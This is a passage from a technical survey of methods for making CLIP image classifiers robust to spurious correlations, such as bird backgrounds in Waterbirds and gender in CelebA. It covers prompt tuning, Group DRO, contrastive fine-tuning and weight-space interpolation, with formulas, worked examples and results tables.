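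DPT then trains the prompt with a weight for each inferred group. For a group g with N_g images, whose correct class gets an average probability of p̄_g, the weight of each image starts as

w_g ∝ exp(η (1 − p̄_g)) / N_g

DPT divides this by the total for the class, so every class has the same total weight. Group size then cancels out, and a group's share of its class depends only on how difficult it is for the current prompt. At η = 0, all groups in a class count equally. If the average probability is 0.9 for waterbirds on water and 0.4 for waterbirds on land, the land group gets 62% of the class weight at η = 1 and 88% at η = 4.

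DPT updates the weights after each batch, keeping 70% of the old weight and adding 30% of the new estimate. This smoothing is useful because the Waterbirds batches contain only 64 images. With true groups, almost half of all random batches that size would have no waterbirds on land.

DPT extracts all image embeddings in advance, without random cropping or other augmentation, and trains for 50 epochs. It uses 6 trainable vectors on Waterbirds and MetaShift and 12 on CelebA. Jiang and colleagues also adapted Group DRO to prompt learning, which shows what true group labels would add.

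| Encoder | Dataset | DPT | Group DRO prompt, true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 81.2% (83.3%) | 83.7% (88.2%) |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 90.0% (91.0%) | 88.5% (92.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | MetaShift | 87.7% (93.4%) | 86.8% (93.8%) |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 86.5% (90.2%) | 87.4% (91.9%) |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 88.4% (89.7%) | 88.9% (91.0%) |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaShift | 93.8% (96.0%) | 92.8% (96.3%) |

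DPT improved on plain CoOp by 28 to 65 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, and was never more than 2.5 points behind the version with true labels. Its worst-group results are slightly below PPA's on those two datasets, but Jiang and colleagues list DPT as using no group labels for validation either. DPT does require the user to name the attribute, as FairerCLIP does.

They also claim the smallest gap between average and worst-group accuracy among methods that don't use group labels. The comparison with other papers' methods is unreliable because it seems to mix plain and reweighted averages. Their zero-shot averages on Waterbirds, 77.0% and 84.0%, look like plain test averages, while their figures for contrastive adapters are identical to the reweighted ones originally reported. A plain average tends to make the gap look smaller. Some baseline entries also look like copying errors, such as one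 projection method having the same three figures for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds and ResNet-50 on CelebA. They trained CoOp and the Group DRO prompt themselves, so those comparisons are more reliable.

### Controllable Prompt Tuning

Controllable Prompt Tuning (CPT), from Phan and colleagues, uses true group labels for both training and validation. It is designed to lower the losses of all groups while making those losses more equal. Group DRO instead concentrates on the group with the highest loss and can neglect the others. That loss may be high because of a few mislabelled images.

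It measures equality by entropy. Let ℓ_i be the average loss of group i, and define

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

H is largest when all the losses are equal. To increase it, one moves the trainable vectors against the sum of the groups' gradients, each multiplied by

p_i (ln p_i + H)

Suppose three groups each have a loss of 0.2 and a fourth has a loss of 1.2. Then p is 0.17 for each of the first three and 0.48 for the fourth, and H is 1.27, compared with a maximum of 1.39. The multipliers are −0.08 for each of the first three and 0.25 for the fourth. A step in this direction tends to lower the large loss, but partly by raising the small ones.

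CPT therefore only approximates the entropy direction. At each step, it finds the weighted average of the four group gradients, with no negative weights, that is as close to this direction as possible. The step must not raise the highest group loss, and it may raise the others no more than the entropy direction would. With four groups, this is a small linear programme. Once the losses are nearly equal, CPT uses the unweighted average of the group gradients.

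CPT is "controllable" because a vector c multiplies the group losses before this balancing. A larger value for a group leads to a lower loss on it. With all values at 1, CPT treats the groups equally.

For CLIP, Phan and colleagues train a prompt of 16 vectors, or 16 × 512 = 8,192 parameters for ResNet-50 and 16 × 768 = 12,288 for ViT-L/14. The table shows their Waterbirds results for prompts trained in three ways, with every value of c set to 1 and reweighted averages in brackets.

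| Encoder | Zero-shot | ERM prompt | Group DRO prompt | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.9% (90.8%) | 64.6% (85.7%) | 76.7% (81.0%) | 79.8% (81.8%) |
| ResNet-101 | 46.8% (91.7%) | 67.2% (88.6%) | 74.0% (86.3%) | 78.9% (83.1%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.1% (90.6%) | 82.2% (96.1%) | 85.5% (93.3%) | 89.2% (92.2%) |
| ViT-L/14@336px | 34.0% (88.5%) | 84.3% (97.4%) | 90.5% (95.8%) | 91.9% (95.6%) |

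CPT has the best worst-group accuracy with every encoder, but its lead over Group DRO is only 1.4 to 4.9 points. The 1.4-point lead is within the margin of error for a group of 642 test images. With three of the four encoders, switching from ERM to Group DRO helped more than switching from Group DRO to CPT. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using the group labels at all.

CPT's effect on average accuracy depends on the encoder. With ResNet-50, CPT would misclassify 182 of 1,000 images if the groups appeared in their training proportions, compared with 92 for zero-shot classification. With ViT-L/14@336px, it improves both average and worst-group accuracy. Raising the values of c for the two common groups with that encoder increased average accuracy to 97.0% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 90.2%. Each new choice of c requires training another prompt.

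Training only a prompt, which has few parameters, lowers worst-group accuracy only slightly. When Phan and colleagues applied the same balancing to the last layers of ResNet-50, which have 14.8 million parameters, worst-group accuracy was 82.8%, three points higher than with the prompt. For ViT-L/14@336px, training the last layer gave 92.9%, one point higher than with the prompt.

None of these CLIP tests include CelebA, where plain CoOp failed. Phan and colleagues report 92.0% on the worst group of CelebA, but with a Vision Transformer that has no text encoder. The trainable vectors go into every layer of the image network, alongside the image patches, so the image embeddings change too. Ordinary training of these vectors gave only 58.3%, which suggests that balancing would also help a CLIP prompt on CelebA. Jiang and colleagues reached about 89% there with text prompts trained using Group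 DRO and group labels.

### Separating the subject from the background

Other methods are designed to keep the background out of the match between image and text, instead of reweighting groups. In *Amend to Alignment*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) attribute the failure of learned prompts on new kinds of data to an unwanted match between the text and spurious features. Their method, CoOPood, adds two small projection layers, one intended to extract the features that define the class and the other to extract the spurious features. One contrastive loss pulls the text embedding towards the class features, and another pushes it away from the spurious ones. They report better results than earlier methods on several out-of-distribution datasets. These results don't measure worst-group accuracy, since a method can do well on a new dataset as a whole and still fail on one of its groups.

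When 95% of the examples fit both descriptions, class labels alone give only weak evidence about whether the bird or the water defines the class, so it is hard to tell which features are spurious. *Decouple before Align* adds outside information by using image segmentation to separate foreground from background before matching either to text. It does this because an image usually contains more context than a prompt that names only an object. Segmentation suits Waterbirds, where the bird and background are physically separate, but would be less useful on CelebA, where hair colour and gender belong to the same person. In *DiMPLE*, Rahman, Yaqub and Mahapatra separate invariant from spurious features in both the image and the text.

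Two methods from the previous section also extend to this kind of training. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports consistent worst-group gains on ViT-L/14 from combining PPA with other ways of training a few parameters. The dual-branch method from 2026 also trains prompts. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 1.6 points higher than CPT's with the same type of encoder, even though CPT had the true group labels.

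*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) optimises a prompt at test time to make the model disregard spurious features. This avoids CoOp's problem on CelebA, where the learned prompt picks up the group proportions of a skewed training set. The test-time prompt still depends on the associations that CLIP learned in pretraining.

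## Full fine-tuning and group-aware objectives

Most of the methods so far can use only the information in the frozen encoder's embedding. Full fine-tuning can add features that the embedding lacks, but the same weight updates can damage features needed to classify examples from the rare groups.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probes on ten tasks where some test images come from a different distribution than the training images. The starting models were CLIP and MoCo-v2, an image encoder trained without labels. On new images from the training distribution, fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on average (85% against 83%), but on the shifted images it was less accurate (59% against 66%).

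They explain this with a network of two linear layers, f(x) = v · Bx, where B computes the features and v is the classifier, or head. For squared error, the gradient for B is

∂L/∂B = −2 Σ_i r_i v x_iᵀ

where r_i is the error on training example i. Each update is built from the training inputs x_i, so it changes the features only in directions that those inputs contain. In any direction perpendicular to all of them, the features stay as pretraining left them. Meanwhile the head adapts to the features that have changed, and it then fits the unchanged ones badly.

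Suppose the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂), and the pretrained layer computes the single feature x₁ + x₂. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with output 2. A linear probe sets the head to 2, which also gives the right output for (0, 1). Fine-tuning in very small steps from a head of zero changes the head and the weight on x₁ together until they reach 1.25 and 1.60. Their product is 2, so the network fits the training example. But the weight on x₂ is still 1, so the output for (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early would not help, because the head never exceeds 1.25 during training.

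The remedy is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example, the probe already fits the training input, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged. On the ten real tasks, this method was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning by 10 points on shifted images and 1 point on unshifted ones. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did and added little computation. Ordinary fine-tuning still did better than a probe on shifted images when the pretrained features were poor or the two datasets were very similar, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1.

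These results concern shifts between datasets, not groups. The ten tasks include Living-17 and satellite images, but those tasks test a model on subclasses or regions that differ from those in training. The theory also concerns directions missing from the training data. Waterbirds on land are rare in the Waterbirds dataset but not missing, so fine-tuning does change their features.

Starting from a probe may not protect rare groups either, because the probe can depend on the background. With CLIP's ResNet-50, fine-tuning could start from a head that classifies only 7.9% of the worst group correctly. The class embeddings, or a probe fitted to group-balanced data, might be a safer starting point, but Kumar and colleagues did not test this on groups.

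*Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, the abstract of a 2022 talk, recommends another way to preserve pretrained information: training only selected parts of the model. The main experiments on CLIP and groups also do this.

### ERM fine-tuning and the worst group

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi et al. (2023) froze both encoders and trained only the projection layers at their ends. You et al. also trained only the projection for every method they compared. The "fine-tuned" models in both studies are therefore not fully fine-tuned.

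The share of the network this leaves trainable depends on the encoder. For ViT-L/14@336px, only the projection matrix is trainable, with about 786,000 weights on the image side. For ResNet-50, Phan and colleagues list 14,789,632 trained parameters. That is exactly the size of CLIP's attention-pooling layer, which combines features from different parts of the image and makes up over a third of the image encoder.

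Yang and colleagues froze the encoders because this gave better average and worst-group accuracy on every dataset in their preliminary experiments. This is direct evidence against full fine-tuning of CLIP on such data, but they give no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in the tests by You et al., with average accuracy in brackets. Group DRO is the only listed method that trains with group labels.

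| Encoder | Dataset | Zero-shot | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 44.9% (90.8%) | 45.6% (94.1%) | 75.1% (83.8%) |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 65.8% (80.7%) | 52.8% (93.9%) | 84.1% (89.5%) |
| ResNet-50 | MetaShift | 79.5% (91.7%) | 73.9% (90.1%) | 83.2% (87.3%) |
| ResNet-50 | CheXpert | 0.0% (80.4%) | 18.5% (90.0%) | 68.3% (75.0%) |
| ViT-L/14@336px | Waterbirds | 34.0% (88.5%) | 57.9% (97.6%) | 90.8% (96.4%) |
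| ViT-L/14@336px | CelebA | 70.6% (85.0%) | 23.3% (94.3%) | 88.3% (91.2%) |
| ViT-L/14@336px | MetaShift | 89.3% (97.1%) | 89.2% (97.4%) | 93.9% (97.4%) |
| ViT-L/14@336px | CheXpert | 0.0% (90.0%) | 14.1% (90.5%) | 67.0% (73.5%) |

The zero-shot result for the Vision Transformer on Waterbirds comes from Yang and colleagues, who used the same model. The corresponding baseline in the CFR tests, 54.4% with an average of 93.5%, exactly matches their ERM result for ResNet-50, so it may be a copying error.

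The harm is again clearest on CelebA, where ERM lowered worst-group accuracy by 13 points with ResNet-50 and by 47 with the Vision Transformer, while average accuracy rose. The two worst-group accuracies after ERM correspond to 95 and 42 correct answers on the 180 blond men, so blond men are presumably the group that lost accuracy. As with CoOp, the Vision Transformer's drop would be nearly zero if measured from the much lower zero-shot baseline in the PPA tests.

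Yang and colleagues left CelebA out because zero-shot CLIP is no less accurate on blond men than on other groups. They concluded that CLIP had not learned the correlation between gender and hair colour. But the same result makes CelebA a good test of whether fine-tuning introduces a correlation that the original model did not use.

On Waterbirds, ERM made almost no difference with ResNet-50 and gained 24 points with the Vision Transformer. Yang and colleagues found gains of 10 and 24 points, respectively. Phan and colleagues list the same figures as Yang and colleagues for ERM and Group DRO on these layers, so they are not a third measurement.

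Part of the Vision Transformer's gain may have little to do with backgrounds. Yang and colleagues give zero-shot accuracy for each group:

| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14@336px |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

ResNet-50 does well when the background matches the bird and badly when it doesn't. The Vision Transformer misses many waterbirds even on water, so it predicts "waterbird" too rarely. Training on class labels can correct that by moving the boundary between the classes, even if the model stays just as sensitive to the background.

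ERM also raised worst-group accuracy on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, from 0% with zero-shot classification to just under 20% at most. On MetaShift, the drop with ResNet-50 amounts to about four more misclassified photographs.

Training more weights by ERM did not improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Phan and colleagues' ERM prompts have far fewer parameters than the projection layers Yang and colleagues trained, but their worst-group accuracy was 10 points higher with ResNet-50 and 26 points higher with the Vision Transformer. The two teams may have tuned their training differently, so we can't attribute the gap to the number of weights.

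### Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the projections with CLIP's contrastive pretraining loss. They paired each image with a prompt containing its class name, drawn from 80 templates. This method needs no group labels for training. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with ResNet-50 and 89.7% with the Vision Transformer, compared with 54.4% and 58.1% for ERM.

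A possible reason is the half of the loss that matches each text to its image among all the images in the batch. Suppose two waterbird images share a prompt, no other image in the batch is close to it, and the temperature is 0.01. If their similarities to the prompt are 0.30 and 0.20, their average loss is 5.0. If both similarities are 0.25, it is 0.69. The loss is therefore lower when all images of a class are equally similar to their prompt, which would help a waterbird on land whose similarity is below that of the others.

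Ordinary cross-entropy has no such effect because it compares the classes separately for each image. If both waterbirds have a similarity of 0.10 to "landbird", their loss is almost zero in either case. Yang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

With ResNet-50, the improvement came with a large drop in average accuracy, to 81.3%. That is 187 errors per 1,000 images when the groups appear in their training proportions, compared with 65 for ERM and 92 for zero-shot classification. With the Vision Transformer, average accuracy rose to 97.2%, slightly above ERM.

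### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as the Waterbirds dataset. With model weights θ and a loss L_g for each group, the objective is

minimise over θ the largest L_g(θ)

This is the same as a contest between the model and a set of group weights q_g, which are never negative and add up to 1:

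min over θ, max over q, of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

For a fixed model, the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. Switching all the weight at every step would make training unstable, so Group DRO moves it gradually. Before each update of the model, it sets

q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h)

where η controls how fast the weights move. The model then takes a gradient step to lower Σ_g q_g L_g.

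Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, and η is 1. Three groups have a loss of 0.2 and the fourth has a loss of 1.2. The multipliers are exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(1.2) = 3.32, so after rescaling, the weights are 0.175 for each of the first three groups and 0.475 for the fourth. The model's next step therefore concentrates on the fourth group. Suppose this changes the losses to 0.3 for the first three and 0.8 for the fourth. The multipliers are now 1.35 and 2.23, and the weights become 0.134 and 0.599.

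The fourth group's weight still rises although its loss has fallen, because the weights depend on the losses added up over all steps so far. It falls again only when another group has a higher loss. In practice the weights change much more slowly. With η at 0.01, the value used by You et al., the same two steps would raise the fourth group's weight only from 0.250 to 0.253.

Group DRO does not work if the network memorises its training images, because the worst group's training loss is then close to zero whether or not the network recognises new images from that group. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a large weight penalty or early stopping, to keep the network from memorising the rare images.

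Phan and colleagues show the problem by training a full ResNet-50, not CLIP's, on Waterbirds. Early in training, Group DRO reached about 91% on the smallest group, but accuracy on the largest group was still about 90.5%. By the time the largest group had converged, the smallest had fallen to 88%. With early stopping based on worst-group validation accuracy, full training with Group DRO reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 86.3% on CelebA, compared with 70.0% and 45.0% for ERM. The paper's own balancing method, applied to the whole network, reached 91.9% and 91.4%.

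These results show that a group-aware objective can work when every weight is trainable, but not whether training all of CLIP is better than training only its last layer.

Group DRO, applied to CLIP's projection layers, beat both zero-shot classification and ERM in all eight comparisons in the first table of this section. On CelebA, it was 18 points better than zero-shot classification with both the ResNet-50 and Vision Transformer encoders. On Waterbirds, its average accuracy was lower than ERM's, by 10 points with ResNet-50 but only 1 point with the Vision Transformer.

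On Waterbirds, however, the group labels added little beyond what CLIP's own loss achieved. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Group DRO reached 73.7% with ResNet-50, less than the 77.1% from contrastive fine-tuning. With the Vision Transformer, Group DRO led by 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error for 642 test images. These comparisons did not include plain contrastive fine-tuning on CelebA, where the group labels might matter more.

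### Describing the spurious attribute in language

Yang and colleagues extended the contrastive loss to include the spurious attribute. They begin by looking for attributes that affect CLIP's accuracy:

1. Run an object detector, OWL-ViT, on the training images to find objects from a long list, leaving out the classes themselves.
2. For each class and object, subtract CLIP's accuracy on images without the object from its accuracy on images with it.
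3. Rank the objects by this difference, and have a person decide which ones are spurious.

The last step is necessary because a large difference can also come from a legitimate feature. For example, CLIP may miss taxis that aren't yellow, even though yellow is a real clue that a car is a taxi. In the ImageNet search, CLIP's ResNet-50 was 62 points less accurate on baby pacifiers when there was no baby in the picture, and 45 points less accurate on can openers when there was no can.

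Each new loss term has nearly the same form as the contrastive loss in contrastive adapting. The main difference is that the denominator includes all the positives at once instead of one at a time. The full loss is the unweighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Brings together | Pushes apart |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP loss | An image and its own prompt | An image and the other prompts in the batch |
| Class image loss | Images of the same class | Images of different classes |
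| Class language loss | Prompts for the same class | Prompts for different classes |
| Spurious image loss | Images of the same group | Images of different groups |
| Spurious language loss | Texts for the same group | Texts for different groups |

The formula for the spurious image loss defines the positives by the attribute alone. On Waterbirds, that would group all images with water together, whatever the bird. In the accompanying explanation, however, waterbirds on water form one group, which is separated from waterbirds on land and from all landbirds. Yang and colleagues presumably meant the latter.

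The spurious image loss needs an attribute label for every training image, while the spurious language loss needs only a description of the attribute, provided that CLIP connects it with the right images. Yang and colleagues normally used one of these two losses, together with the CLIP loss and both class losses.

The two language losses compare texts with texts, so they have an effect only if the text projection is also trainable. The parameter counts Phan and colleagues give for this method cover only the image side and are therefore probably too low. For ViT-L/14, the text projection would add 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights.

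The table compares versions of the loss on Waterbirds with ResNet-50. Every row includes the CLIP loss.

| Added terms | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| Both class losses, spurious language loss | 77.5% | 84.7% |
| Both class losses, spurious image loss | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| All four | 78.2% | 86.9% |
| Class language loss, spurious language loss | 75.1% | 88.0% |
| Class language loss, spurious image loss | 72.0% | 83.8% |

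The new terms hardly change worst-group accuracy. The best version gained 1.1 points over the CLIP loss alone, less than the margin of error for the 2,255 test images of landbirds on water. The terms do improve average accuracy, by almost six points when all four are used. With the Vision Transformer, the two main versions reached 89.7% and 90.5% on the worst group, compared with 89.7% for the CLIP loss alone.

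Yang and colleagues report gains over ERM of 23 points with ResNet-50 and 32 with the Vision Transformer, at the same average accuracy. The CLIP loss alone accounts for nearly all of both gains. However, average accuracy stayed the same only with the Vision Transformer. With ResNet-50, it fell from 93.5% to 84.7% or less.

They also argue that their models are right for better reasons. GradCAM, a method that marks the image regions most important to a class score, gives one heat map for each class. Their measure, the adjusted intersection-over-union (AIoU), compares how well the two maps overlap the box around the bird:

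AIoU = o_true / (o_true + o_other)

where o_true is the overlap for the correct class and o_other the overlap for the other class. In the worst group, this score was 0.13 for the CLIP loss alone and 0.50 to 0.59 for the two main versions of the new loss.

A low score does not necessarily mean that the model uses the background. With the CLIP loss alone, the scores were about 0.1 for both groups of landbirds and about 0.9 for both groups of waterbirds, so the "waterbird" map covered the bird in every kind of image. A classifier that detects waterbird features and predicts "landbird" when it finds none would show the same pattern. Untrained CLIP also scored 0.48 in its worst group, although it misclassified most of that group's images.

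You et al. tested two versions of the method on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was about 75% with ResNet-50 and 86% to 88% with the Vision Transformer. These results are 10 to 17 points better than zero-shot classification, but below Group DRO in each case.

On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues' new loss was no more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning (ERM). When they fine-tuned CLIP's ResNet-50 to tell baby pacifiers from water bottles, both methods raised worst-group accuracy from 30.8% to 96.2%. For can openers and letter openers, ERM lowered it from 75.0% to 68.0%, and the new loss reached at most 72.0%. These groups have about 25 test images each, so ERM's drop for can openers may come from two images. The gain for pacifiers is too large to be chance, and shows that ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce CLIP's reliance on a correlation it learned in pretraining.

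### Finding correlations in the trained weights

Looking for attributes that lower accuracy works only if the data includes images without them. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, avoid this requirement by examining the weights of a trained linear classifier. Their method, BEE, has four steps:

1. Use the class embeddings as the starting weights of a linear layer, and train it on frozen CLIP embeddings by ERM.
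2. Caption the training images automatically, extract short phrases, and remove any that describe a class.
3. Score each remaining phrase for each class.
4. Keep the highest-scoring phrases, with a cut-off where the sorted scores level off.

If w_k is the trained weight vector of class k and e is the text embedding of a phrase, its score is

w_k · e − min_j (w_j · e)

A phrase scores high if it is much closer to one class's weights than to another's. On Waterbirds, the method found phrases such as "forest floor" for landbirds and "swimming in the water" for waterbirds. On CelebA, it found "man" and "hat" for people who aren't blond, and nothing for those who are.

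On ImageNet, the word "firemen" scored high for the class "fire truck". To test this association, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen but no truck. The classifier on CLIP embeddings recognised the peafowl in every picture without firemen. When firemen were present, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of pictures and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks. A small test with real photographs gave similar results.

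They conclude that such correlations persist after full fine-tuning, because many other ImageNet classifiers, most of them trained in full, also did worse on the same pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl pictured with firemen, and a ViT-L/16 recognised 55.9%. But they did not fully fine-tune the CLIP model whose weights they had examined. The failures also vary widely with training. A ResNet-50 with newer weights recognised 80.1%, and several networks pretrained on SWAG recognised over 99%.

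The SWAG networks allow a more direct comparison, because six of them were tested both with a linear classifier on frozen features and with full fine-tuning on ImageNet. Adding firemen to pictures of peafowl lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points for the frozen networks and 3 for the fine-tuned ones. Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog lowered accuracy by 12 points for the frozen networks and 14 for the fine-tuned ones. Full fine-tuning therefore neither removed these correlations nor clearly made them worse. The fine-tuned versions take larger images, which may have affected the results, and none of the six is a CLIP model.

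Knowing the name of a spurious attribute is most useful when no training example breaks the attribute's correlation with the class. Păduraru and colleagues removed the rare groups from the training data and trained linear classifiers on CLIP's ViT-L/14 embeddings. Group DRO can't help in this setting because each class has only one group left, so reweighting the groups can only balance the classes. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.9% on Waterbirds and 8.1% on CelebA, compared with 43.2% and 9.6% for ERM.

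Adding a penalty that keeps the weights of all the classes equally similar to each phrase BEE had found raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 57.9%, while the same penalty with random phrases gave 46.6%. On CelebA, the penalty with BEE's phrases reached only 10.4%, far below the model's zero-shot accuracy of 72.8%.

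## Interpolating between zero-shot and trained weights

Training on skewed data can destroy abilities that zero-shot CLIP had, such as recognising blond men in CelebA. One way to recover some of them is to average the weights of the two models after training. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, called this WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. With zero-shot weights θ_0 and trained weights θ_1, the new model has the weights

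θ = (1 − α) θ_0 + α θ_1

where α = 0 gives the zero-shot model and α = 1 the trained one. The formula can apply to a linear head alone or to the whole image encoder and its head. Trying another α needs no further training. PPA's "weight-space ensembling" is a different operation.

### When a mixture corrects both models

For a linear head, mixing the weights is the same as mixing the scores, because both classifiers see the same embedding u:

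((1 − α) w_0 + α w_1) · u = (1 − α)(w_0 · u) + α (w_1 · u)

Take a task with two classes, and let an image's margin be the score of its correct class minus the score of the other. A positive margin means a correct prediction. Suppose one image has a margin of −1 under the zero-shot classifier and +3 under the trained one, while a second image has +2 and −3. Their margins under the mixture are

first image: −1 × (1 − α) + 3α = 4α − 1

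second image: 2 × (1 − α) − 3α = 2 − 5α

The first is positive when α is above 0.25, and the second is positive when α is below 0.4. Any α between those values classifies both images correctly, although each original classifier gets one wrong.

If the second image's zero-shot margin is 0.5 instead of 2, its mixed margin becomes 0.5 − 3.5α, which is positive only when α is below 0.14. The first image still needs an α above 0.25, so no mixture classifies both correctly. In general, a suitable α exists only if the product of the two positive margins is larger than the product of the two negative ones, so each classifier needs a large margin where it is right and a small one where it is wrong. The products are 6 and 3 in the first case, and 1.5 and 3 in the second.

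If both classifiers get an image wrong in a two-class task, no α can correct the error, because any weighted average of two negative margins is negative. With more classes, interpolation sometimes corrects the error. Suppose the zero-shot scores for three classes are 2, 3 and 0, the trained scores are 2, 0 and 3, and the first class is correct. Both classifiers are wrong, but an equal mixture has scores of 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so it picks the first class.

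The best α also depends on the scale of the weights. If the trained weights in the first example were ten times as large, the trained classifier would make the same predictions, but the range of α that works would shrink to 0.03–0.06. For ALIGN, an image-text model similar to CLIP, Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the zero-shot weights before mixing.

They also tested whether real classifiers are more confident where they are more useful, using linear heads trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the trained head had larger margins on average than the zero-shot head. On datasets that differ from ImageNet, the zero-shot head had larger margins, so its predictions tended to prevail over the trained head's on the datasets where it was more useful.

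Rare groups may not follow this pattern. A sketch of a lemon looks unlike the ImageNet training photographs, which could make the trained head less confident. But a waterbird in a forest has a background that appears thousands of times in the Waterbirds training set, nearly always behind a landbird. A probe that relies on the background can therefore misclassify the waterbird with high confidence, as with the margin of −3 in the example.

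### Worst-group results for interpolated probes

Zhang and Ré tested the linear version on CLIP embeddings. They tried values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The last column of the table compares the result with the zero-shot classifier or the probe, whichever had the higher worst-group accuracy.

| Encoder | Dataset | Worst group (average) | Gain over the better of the two |
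|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 49.8% (91.0%) | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 85.6% (88.6%) | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Living-17 | 53.3% (90.8%) | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10.02 | 58.2% (79.1%) | 6.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 65.9% (97.6%) | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 80.0% (87.4%) | 17.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | Living-17 | 84.0% (98.6%) | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-10.02 | 87.5% (97.0%) | 0.0 |

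The first row uses the higher zero-shot baseline of 49.8%, because the chosen mixture there was probably the zero-shot classifier itself.

The last column has no losses partly because of the tuning. The 11 values include both original classifiers, so the chosen mixture can't do worse than either on the validation images.

CelebA suits interpolation because the two classifiers make opposite mistakes. With ResNet-50, zero-shot CLIP calls too many people blond and the probe too few. The mixture also does better than picking one of the two classifiers at random for each image, a baseline Wortsman and colleagues describe. With ResNet-50, zero-shot CLIP gets 74.0% of its worst group right, and the probe gets 11.9% of blond men. Even if each were perfect on the group where the other does worst, the best random choice would reach just under 80% on the worst group. The same calculation gives at most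 75% for ViT-L/14. The mixtures beat both limits, so the size of the margins must carry useful information.

Mixing in the probe makes the classifier less likely to predict "blond", which might explain part of the gain. Raising the score that zero-shot CLIP needs to predict "blond" would also make that prediction less likely. Comparing the mixture with a zero-shot classifier adjusted in this way would show how much the probe itself contributes.

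The mixture's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is four to five points below that of contrastive adapters with either encoder, which is a small gap given how few blond men are in the test set. Interpolation also doesn't require guessing which training images belong to rare groups.

On Waterbirds, contrastive adapters are 34 points ahead of weight interpolation with ResNet-50 and 21 points ahead with ViT-L/14. Interpolation probably does poorly with ResNet-50 because both classifiers fail on the same images, those whose background conflicts with the bird. The grid of α values may also have been too coarse. If the probe's weights were much larger than the zero-shot weights, the useful range could lie between 0 and 0.1, which Zhang and Ré did not test.

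Choosing α without group labels would be risky. On CelebA with ResNet-50, the mixture makes 114 errors per 1,000 images and the probe makes 53, so someone who picked α by average accuracy would end up close to the probe. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the target data. That avoids the choice, but the probe's influence at 0.5 still depends on the scale of its weights.

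### Mixing whole networks

When training changes the whole network, averaging the weights is no longer the same as averaging the scores, and the average of two good networks can be a bad one. For example, suppose a network has two weights, b and v, and multiplies its input by b and then by v. If both weights are 1 before training and 2 afterwards, the two networks multiply the input by 1 and by 4. The halfway network has weights of 1.5 and multiplies the input by 2.25, close to the average of 2.5. But a trained network with weights of −2 and −2 also multiplies the input by 4. The halfway weights are then −0.5 and −0.5, which multiply the input by only 0.25.

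Averaging the weights of large networks trained from separate random starting points usually gives a model that performs no better than chance. WiSE-FT avoids this because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and apparently stays close enough to them that the interpolated models still work. Wortsman and colleagues observed that accuracy remains high between the two sets of weights, but they leave the reason open. Interpolation moves every weight part of the way back to its zero-shot value, so it may also undo some of the feature distortion that fine-tuning causes.

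They tested the method mainly by fine-tuning on ImageNet and measuring accuracy on five other datasets with the same classes. The table gives results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and two of the five: ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The last column is the mean over all five.

| α | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Mean of five shifted datasets |
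|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 77.6% | 49.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 80.1% | 54.6% | 63.0% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 78.7% | 52.2% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 82.6% | 75.2% | 47.4% | 60.6% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 65.6% | 36.7% | 53.8% |

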